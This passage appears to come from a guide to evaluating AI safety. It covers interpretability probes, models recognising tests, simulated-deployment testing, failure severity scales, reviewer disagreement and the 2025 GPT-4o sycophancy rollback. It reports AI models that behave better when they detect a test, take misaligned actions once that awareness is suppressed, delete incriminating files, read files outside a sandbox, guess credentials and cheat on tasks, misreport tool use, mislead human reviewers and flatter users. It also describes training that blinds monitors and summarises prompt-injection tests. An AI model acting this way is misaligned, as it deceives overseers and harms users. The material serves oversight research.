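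These figures are 53 points apart, but they measure different things. A fairer comparison is accuracy, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the answers. Basu and colleagues also graded the answers with a keyword search that missed some correct ones, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the share of hazards identified to 72.9% and reduced the 53-point gap to 25 points.

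The probe's AUROC may also overstate how well it detects hazards. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and these included 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages and included only 12. A probe that could only distinguish which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 83%.

Even so, some of the gap is real. The model missed 39 hazards under the better search, while the probe made 15 errors in total, so the probe must have caught at least 24 hazards that the model missed. A team therefore has to measure a model's warnings directly, because such a probe can't show that the model will warn its users. Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe as a separate alarm, which would use the information without relying on the model to act on it.

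Steering was much less successful at closing the gap. The best method led the model to detect 19 of the 79 hazards it had originally missed, but also to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. Strengthening SAE features associated with hazards changed no answers. This was a weak test of SAEs, however, because around 1,455 features were active on a typical token, far too many for the short, readable list an SAE should produce.

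### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a sign in the activations, such as a feature for concealment, appears in 60% of bad runs and 5% of other runs. It is 12 times as common in bad runs, which sounds like strong evidence. But if only 1 run in 1,000 is bad, most of the runs with the sign are harmless:

chance that a flagged run is bad = (0.001 × 0.60) / (0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2%

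Of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the sign appears in 60 of them. It also appears in 4,995 of the other 99,900. A team that read all 5,055 flagged transcripts would find most of the bad runs, so the sign is useful for deciding what to read. But it is weak evidence about any particular run, because only about 1% of flagged runs are bad. Its absence isn't very reassuring either, because it lowers a run's chance of being bad only from 0.1% to 0.04%.

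The same sign is much more useful in runs that already look suspicious. If one in five of those runs is bad, and the sign's rates in bad runs and in harmless runs are the same as before, seeing it raises the chance that a run is bad from 20% to 75%. This is a good reason to use the NLA on transcripts that behavioral monitoring has already flagged, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But harmless runs that look suspicious may show the sign more often than ordinary runs do, so the team would need to measure the false-alarm rate again for that group.

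### How training can spoil the evidence

A monitor can stop working if training changes what it reads. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Someone who monitored only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

Training on internal readings could cause the same problem. When Dingeto trained small models to bring their activations closer to an NLA-style reconstruction, the models predicted text as well as before, but a probe could no longer find information it had previously read, and neither could newly trained probes.

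Ordinary training can also make a probe outdated. In Dingeto's experiments, probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, even though the activations still contained the information. A simple mathematical adjustment to the activations restored the accuracy. A team that built its probe on an early snapshot should test it again on the final version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a Claude model, but they didn't study this carefully.

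A team can make a deception probe less reliable even if it never trains the model on the probe's readings. If the team keeps adjusting the training data until the probe stops flagging anything, it may have removed the deception, or it may have produced a model whose deception the probe misses. A probe that has guided training is no longer an independent check on the result, so it makes sense to keep another one that isn't used during training.

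### Checks a team can demand

A finding from a model's internals is much more convincing if a second method supports it. Steering is often a good choice because it can show that the first method was wrong. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled as Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

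Steering with an edited NLA description is less conclusive. In the odd-number experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and took the effect as evidence that the original had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld object that the edit may have given the model new information, that even numbers were penalized, as a new prompt would. If so, the experiment shows that the activation can affect the answer, but not that it originally contained a belief about rewards.

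A second method also helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two signs both have the 60% and 5% rates from the earlier example and their errors are independent, a run that shows both has about a 13% chance of being bad, compared with 1.2% for one sign. If both signs come from the same NLA, their errors will probably overlap, so the gain will be smaller.

The team should also ask for a control. Basu and colleagues tried to correct a second model, Steerling-8B, by suppressing the internal concepts most closely linked to hazards. This corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards, but suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Without the random control, the 17 corrections would have looked like a modest success.

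For a probe or an NLA, the control is a set of ordinary runs that resemble the bad ones as closely as possible. A small set leaves the false-alarm rate very uncertain. If a sign appears in 5 of 100 control runs, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. In the earlier example, the chance that a flagged run is bad would then be from about 0.5% to 2.7%.

Finally, the team should test the method on held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to build or tune it. Dingeto trained a classifier alongside a model to detect 512 words. Because each word was rare, the classifier achieved a low training error by always answering "absent". A new probe showed that this training had made none of the words easier to detect.

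Held-out cases are most useful when they resemble real use more closely than the training cases do. A good test of the clinical probe would be to train it on the cases the doctor wrote and try it on the real messages. But the real messages contain only 12 hazards, so even if the probe found them all, its true detection rate could be as low as 76%.

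## Did the model behave differently because it was being tested?

A test predicts real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Language models can often recognize a test, and may behave better when they do. Suppose the agent that manages customer records deletes data without approval in 10% of the situations it treats as real work, but never in those it treats as tests. The team will measure a deletion rate of 9% if the agent recognizes 10% of their scenarios as tests, and 4% if it recognizes 60%. In both cases, the rate for real customers is still 10%.

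This can also spoil comparisons between models, the main use of Anthropic's audit scores, if one model recognizes more of the scenarios. In the example, an agent that recognized 60% of scenarios would look more than twice as safe as one that recognized 10%, even if both treated real customers' data the same way.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often generated statements that it was being tested.

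### Awareness in the text

Anthropic calls evaluation awareness "verbalized" when the model's answer or written reasoning mentions being in an evaluation, and "latent" when evidence from inside the model suggests that it treats the situation as an evaluation. "Unverbalized" awareness is latent awareness that the model doesn't mention.

It is easy to count how often a model says it is being tested, and the rate rose sharply with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the model to classify situations as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it seems to have mentioned tests more often without getting better at recognizing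 them.

Training may partly explain why models mention being tested. One of Anthropic's test sets consisted of honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on very similar scenarios, and *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that mentions of a test on this set rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. Anthropic left such prompts out of the training of its next large model, Opus 4.5, but *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Opus 4.5 still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI, reports a similar trend in OpenAI's models, with a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one training run.

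A simple response is to discard the transcripts in which the model mentions a test and score the rest. Anthropic points out that this works only if the model always says when it suspects it is being tested.

### Counting what the model leaves out

Anthropic checked transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos Preview for unverbalized awareness of being tested. A judge model first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Anthropic then took one activation at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about what it will write. An NLA described each activation, and a grader checked the description for signs that the model saw the situation as a test.

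In 83.0% of turns, there was no sign of latent or verbalized awareness of being tested. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, most of it unverbalized.

In the same data, about 29% of conversations showed unverbalized awareness in at least one turn (71.3% had none). A conversation with several turns has several chances to show it. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance of showing it at least once. Most full investigations contained some latent awareness, but each can include dozens of conversations, and some have a "debrief" that discusses evaluation openly. The share of turns probably understates how many scores awareness could have influenced, because the judge scores whole transcripts and a suspicion in the first turn can affect everything that follows.

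Anthropic ran the same check on 465 coding transcripts from its own staff. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed latent awareness, and none showed verbalized awareness. This suggests that the method doesn't flag test awareness indiscriminately, but ordinary coding is an easy control. Anthropic warns that false positives could be more common in real situations with higher stakes, which would resemble the audit more closely.

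In one audit scenario, a user of a fictional darknet market asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real. In the NLA descriptions, the exchange was called a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Anthropic would want the model to refuse, but this refusal is weaker evidence of how the model would answer a request it believed was real.

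### Can an NLA detect awareness?

Because nobody can check an NLA's claims about what a model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect how likely Claude Opus 4.6 was to think it was being tested, then checked whether the NLA readings changed as expected. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the NLA's description of any one of them indicated a test. An automated grader judged the descriptions, and two of the researchers, who graded 186 of them by hand, agreed with it on 97%.

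The researchers first compared test transcripts with real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 real coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. On one coding benchmark, the NLA descriptions sometimes included the benchmark's name.

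With only 50 transcripts, though, the noise floor could be from about 1% to 13%. An evaluation with a 6% reading may therefore be no different from real use, but a much higher reading is harder to explain as noise.

In the second check, steering the model by adding a direction for evaluation awareness raised the NLA-measured rate on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The third check made the prompts more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help reading the result. Across eleven evaluations, the rate was never higher on the rewritten prompts than on the originals, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

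These checks support using the rate to compare evaluations or conditions, but they don't make it a calibrated measure. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The 50-token rule is also arbitrary and strongly affects the result. Suppose the method wrongly indicates awareness at one token in 1,000, independently each time. Among transcripts with no test awareness, it would flag 4.9% when sampling 50 tokens from each and 18% when sampling 200.

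The measure can also miss awareness. In a blackmail evaluation, where the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test more often than the NLA detected awareness. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss the short passage that mentioned the test. The descriptions showed no awareness even at tokens near that passage.

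Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two problems with the simpler method of asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The model could then combine clues it hadn't put together while responding, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

Probes may not measure the same thing as NLAs. Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every probe distinguished real chats from benchmark prompts better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.7. Some of this may reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats, rather than what the model believes. The probe scores also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for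 four of the six models it was no better than a random direction could achieve.

### Suppressing awareness

None of these measurements shows whether awareness of being tested changed what the model did. To find out, Anthropic uses steering to suppress that awareness during a test, subtracting the directions that represent it from the model's activations. It then repeats the test with unrelated directions as a control. If misbehavior increases only when Anthropic subtracts the awareness directions, awareness was probably preventing some of it.

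Anthropic published this test for Sonnet 4.5, as part of what it believed to be the first investigation of a frontier model's internals before release. It tried 14 directions. Ten came from SAE features, such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts.

| Test set | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
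|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, subtracting ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the test, and its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for only part of the improvement over earlier models.

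The honeypot set had only 100 prompts, and 8–9% was the highest result from 14 directions, most of which gave between 0% and 5%. That figure therefore probably slightly overestimates the rate for that direction. It is also a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave with real users, because most real work doesn't offer such temptations. But the result shows that a score of zero can depend on the model recognizing the test.

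The effect of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested varies between models. Hua reports that doing this in Opus 4.5 made it mention tests less but had little effect on its misalignment. Hua tentatively suggests that because Anthropic hadn't trained Opus 4.5 on honeypots, its good behavior depended less on recognizing a test.

For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic subtracted directions for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The effect depended on the type of behavior:

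- Cooperation with misuse by users increased most.
- Compliance with harmful system prompts and unprompted deception of users increased less. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.
- Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

Overall misalignment remained below that of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A team reading the rubric scores for this model should therefore treat the misuse score as somewhat optimistic and the power-seeking scores as less so. The pattern also fits Anthropic's explanation for Sonnet 4.5, that recognizing a test may simply make a model's ethical principles more prominent. Without that reminder, Sonnet 4.5 mostly went along with harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing its own goals.

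In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the successor to Sonnet 4.6 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models and that its internals could largely distinguish tests from real use. It described the effects on behavior as modest so far. The September card for Mythos 5.1 says that the model voiced awareness of being tested about as much as previous models did. In that card's analysis of the model's internals, Anthropic reports no test in which it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so readers can't tell how much the audit scores depended on that awareness.

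### Is it the awareness or the steering?

The most obvious objection is that steering may damage the model and make it behave badly for reasons unrelated to awareness. Strong steering can cause damage, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments, one model returned empty responses at some strengths. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled output negligible. The random directions also help to rule out damage as the explanation.

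Subtler damage from steering is harder to rule out. With one awareness direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In another scenario, the steered model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that doing so violated the policy, so confusion isn't a good explanation for that case.

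The direction may also represent more than awareness. If it partly represented ethical behavior, subtracting it would make the model less ethical even if awareness had no effect. Random directions don't control for this. Anthropic replies that its contrasting prompts contain nothing about good or bad conduct and that the examples for its SAE features don't suggest ethics either. This makes the problem less likely, but Anthropic says it can't rule the problem out. Another useful control would be to suppress the same directions in real tasks that the model doesn't treat as tests. If misbehavior rose there too, awareness would be a poor explanation for the increase.

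Suppression can also be incomplete, in which case the test understates the effect. Hua would like Anthropic to steer at several layers until the model stops mentioning tests. A commenter on Hua's post objects that the model might stop only because steering has made it less willing to voice its suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results for Opus 4.6 are somewhat reassuring. On the three alignment evaluations where awareness was noticeable before suppression, stronger suppression steadily reduced both NLA-measured awareness and mentions of tests. A team can check whether both fall in its own model before relying on a suppression test.

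Awareness also doesn't always change behavior. Mythos Preview showed particularly high rates of unverbalized awareness in some audit scenarios, such as those in which it faced being shut down, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in its alignment scores on them. In a long scenario with Mythos 5.1, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. The NLA descriptions referred to a graded exercise, while the model kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist, as it might have done for a real person.

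Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic lists cases in which Mythos 5.1 apparently thought that the environment was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse, then complied anyway. In other cases, it apparently recognized that an opportunity for an unauthorized action was part of a test, and took it. A model that sees no real victim may be less careful, so its test score could be worse than its conduct in real use. Anthropic's audit now also measures whether a model takes severely harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. This behavior is dangerous in itself because the model could be wrong. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed it much less often than Mythos 5.

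A team therefore can't correct a score by assuming that knowing it is being tested always makes the model look better. Opposite effects could also cancel out in an average, so it makes sense to compare steered and unsteered results for each type of behavior and to read the transcripts that changed most.

### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic filtered out some needlessly implausible messages from the investigator model. Without this filtering, the awareness scores would have been about 25% higher. Using real conversations can remove many more of these clues.

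Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's version in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team takes a random sample of people's conversations with the current model and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next reply. Graders then look for misbehavior in these replies, and the team uses the rates to forecast how often the candidate will misbehave after release.

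To check how realistic the simulated conversations were, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labeled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, 5.38% of the real ones, and 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of traditional tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests seemed to involve people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

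The models' written reasoning showed the same contrast. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. These measures use only text, so they can't rule out awareness that a model didn't put into words. But a simulated conversation is real up to the point where the new reply begins, so the model has few clues that it is being tested.

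Realistic tests are only useful if they predict behavior. The researchers checked 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the rates themselves were about as accurate overall as assuming no change from the previous model, partly because many rates hardly moved.

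The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

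Agents are harder to simulate because their actions affect files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the team is trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same coding session, and picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

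Ivanov says that his tests for scheming are indistinguishable from real use. He argues that it doesn't matter much if a model always suspects a test, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. That is right for predicting behavior, because the model would then behave the same way in both. But if such a model is reckless whenever it thinks nothing is real, it would be reckless in real use too.

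For the agent that manages customer records, a team could replay past requests with the candidate model and simulated tools, then count how often it deletes the wrong data. This should work well for common mistakes. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and past conversations may not test the model's new abilities. When such failures would be severe, the team still has to construct scenarios that make them more likely. It should report the scores on those scenarios alongside the share of runs that show signs of test awareness. If it has access to the model's internals, it should also report the scores with that awareness suppressed.

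## Which failures must people review?

People should read every failure that might be severe, because a team can't decide how to respond from the failure rate alone. The agent that manages customer records might delete data without approval in four of 10,000 runs. The rate is 0.04% whether it deleted four test entries or the only copies of four customers' histories, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

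Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded the actions of an office agent in prompt-injection tests, which usually record only whether an attack succeeded. A defense that removed risky tools cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent still reached the attacker's address through a tool the defense had left in place, and the benchmark's own check did not detect it.

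A second defense cut the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but runs with the two worst kinds of outcome rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks it failed to stop became more dangerous. That conclusion is too strong for only 50 runs with the defense and 50 without. Chance alone would split four such runs at least this unevenly about 62% of the time, though all four are still worth reading.

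### A severity scale

A severity scale helps reviewers decide which failures need the most attention. For the customer records agent, a team might use five levels:

| Level | Harm, reversibility and reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | The user can undo it in seconds | The agent writes a date in the wrong format |
| 2. Moderate | Staff can fully repair it | It overwrites 40 addresses, which staff restore from a backup |
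| 3. Severe | Permanent harm to one customer | It deletes the only copy of a customer's history |
| 4. Major | Permanent harm to many people | It sends thousands of customers' bank details to an outside company |
| 5. Critical | Major harm that the agent hides or knows is forbidden, or any threat to life | It deletes every customer's records and alters the log to hide this |

Concealment and good evidence of intent each raise a failure by one level. Intent here means that the agent recognized an action as forbidden and took it anyway. Overwriting 40 addresses becomes severe if the agent reports that it changed nothing, because staff may not notice until the backup has expired. Intent is the hardest factor to judge, since a model's written reasoning and readings of its internals can both mislead, so it makes sense to record the level both with and without intent. An apparently innocent motive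 should never lower the level, because the customer's history is lost whatever the motive.

Owiredu-Ashley grades severity on seven levels, based on whether an action was reversible, reached another party or gave anyone new access. A program can work out the level from a log, but the scale doesn't measure how much harm was done. An unauthorized meeting invitation to one outsider ranks above the permanent deletion of all the user's own files. Three judge models usually agreed with the program's grades, but they missed every chain of escalating actions and graded each by a single step, so reviewers should read the whole transcript of a severe failure, not just the passage that a judge picks out.

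The examples also need to suit the decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale whose top level means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. That threshold may suit comparisons of risks to society, but the loss of all a company's customer data could fall far below it.

Anthropic considered similar factors when an outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic rated the incident low severity because the model didn't try to hide what it did, changed nothing outside the test, used no offensive hacking techniques and didn't seem to be looking for weaknesses. The partner also considered it a borderline case, not a severe breach.

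The rating is reasonable for what happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that the same flaw could in theory have allowed much more than reading files. A team could record potential harm separately so that a lucky outcome doesn't hide a dangerous weakness. Following up the single case was also useful, because the partner searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test. The partner fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5, so nobody knows what that model would have done.

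Readers of a system card can judge only the incidents it describes. According to Mythos 5's review of a draft of the card, Anthropic had internally grouped the sandbox incident with two others, which the card covers only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needs outside partners' approval to describe them and considers both less concerning than the one it published.

### Choosing what to read

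Some sets of failures are small enough to read in full. Anthropic checked by hand that every successful attack in its browser tests was in a low-severity scenario. For larger sets, a team can read every flagged output and a random share of the rest. The random share is necessary because monitoring can miss problems, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns.

Suppose a judge model flags 200 of 10,000 outputs. People read all 200 and find that 60 are severe failures. They also read a random 490 of the other 9,800 and find one more. Each output in the random sample represents 20 unflagged outputs, so the estimated total is

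60 + 1 × (9,800 / 490) = 80

The weighting is essential because the reviewers deliberately read the most suspicious outputs. They found 61 severe failures in 690 outputs, and applying that rate to all 10,000 would give 884, which is 11 times too high.

The 60 flagged failures add no sampling error, because people read every flagged output. But finding one severe failure in 490 sampled unflagged outputs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or between 1 and 111 severe failures among all the unflagged outputs. The total could therefore be from about 61 to 171, a range that is wide mostly because the estimate for unflagged outputs rests on one case. The judge flagged an estimated 75% of severe failures, but the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 98%.

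Reading more unflagged outputs is the simplest way to narrow the range. If people read 1,960 of them and found four severe failures, the estimate would still be 80, but the range would be about 65 to 111.

The team could instead concentrate on outputs that the judge almost flagged. If 800 outputs scored just below the cutoff, people could use the same 490 readings to review 400 of these and 90 of the remaining 9,000. Each severe failure found among the 400 would add only 2 to the estimate, but each one found among the 90 would add 100. Even if the 90 contained none, there could be up to about 300 severe failures among the 9,000. This approach works well only if the judge's scores are a good guide to where the failures are.

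### A problem found by reading

Human readers can also find failures that automated checks handle badly. Anthropic trains its models on computer-use tasks, in which a model operates a simulated desktop. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, people reviewing this work noticed that some tasks rewarded destructive actions. A few showed the model a login screen without the credentials, which encouraged it to guess them. Automated classifiers struggle with such tasks because it is often unclear what counts as cheating.

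Anthropic then tested whether the habit carried over to computer-use tasks that hadn't shown this problem in training. All the Claude models tested tried to guess credentials in every run when they reached a login screen without any, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious in about 20% of runs. Yet on a fixed set of older training tasks, a classifier for credential misuse had flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes, and none of Mythos 5.1's. The classifier catches only clear-cut cases, and the older tasks may have given the models little reason to guess.

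After the discovery, Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Its earlier checks had used less capable models that couldn't find some of the shortcuts, and it hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. It removed the affected tasks from future training until it could improve them. That should help later models, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on them. In further tests on new computer-use tasks, the model still cheated about 15% of the time.

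### When reviewers disagree

In the worked example, the estimate of 80 depends on one person's verdict on one unflagged output. The estimate should be 60 if that output wasn't a severe failure, and 100 if the reader missed a second one. A second person should therefore read the output without seeing the first verdict. They should also read some of the outputs the first reader passed, because rereading only the failures can lower the count but never raise it.

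If the two readers disagree, a third person with relevant expertise can read the transcript and both sets of reasons, then decide. The team should keep the original verdicts, because many overturned verdicts may mean the scale is unclear.

Expert reviewers don't always agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement.

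Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of disagreement by a factor of about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Reviewers of an agent should therefore see the user's full request and what the tools returned. This is an easy improvement, but it won't resolve most disputes, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A judge model can't settle them either. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a judge model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another on the same data, so its verdict is worth roughly as much as one more physician's.

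Reviewers agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. They also disagreed more on responses about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage, than on those about ADHD.

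One quality the psychiatrists scored was whether the response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another had given a 4. Interviews revealed a consistent standard behind these identical scores, which might otherwise look like a result of fatigue. The stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither view.

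Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. A team can still decide whether its product must give the reminder, and then reviewers only have to check whether it is there. The overruled psychiatrist may be right, so the team should record the objection with its decision. Konrad and colleagues similarly want evaluators to report disagreement instead of averaging it away, and to preserve named minority reports.

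Raters can agree without being experts if the criteria are clear. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters reached substantial agreement on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, but the researchers left testing experts as raters to future work. The agreement is evidence that the criteria were clear, but it doesn't establish that a psychiatrist would reach the same verdicts.

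Fatigue can also make readers miss failures. At ten minutes each, the 690 outputs in the worked example would take 115 hours to read, or 230 hours with two readers. Staying alert is hard when only one output in 490 is a severe failure. The team can measure how many failures a reader misses by adding known failures to the queue without identifying them. If the reader catches 16 of 20, the estimate of 80 should probably be closer to 100. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue should also help, because readers may skim outputs they know the judge approved.

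### Convincing mistakes

Even an attentive reviewer may accept a wrong answer if it is persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. RLHF, a common method of training a model on human preferences, made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on a question-answering test and 18.3% on a programming test. The models are now old, but reviewers still work under time limits.

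An explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge answers to science and math problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Their results imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw an argument that the answer was correct, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against it. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. Still, a team that shows reviewers a judge model's reasons for passing an output would be sensible to show them the best case for failing it too.

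It is safer for reviewers to reach a verdict before they see the judge model's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones. A judge model that is usually right could have the same effect on reviewers.

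Training doesn't seem to eliminate this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

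### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some failures are hard to catch because people like them. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests gave generally positive results, as did A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

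OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and released the update because users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call". User approval in the A/B tests was particularly weak evidence, because people may approve of a model that flatters them. The model's training shared this weakness because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to it, which probably made the model more agreeable.

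By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. For some releases, it planned to have users who volunteer to give feedback try the model earlier.

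The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If such false alarms are common, blocking every release that feels wrong to someone would cause many unnecessary delays. A team can instead ask the testers which conversations bothered them, have other people read those and name the behavior, then search a random sample for more examples. Doing this for GPT-4o might have given OpenAI a measured rate of flattery before the update reached everyone.

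## What do pilot use and production monitors add?

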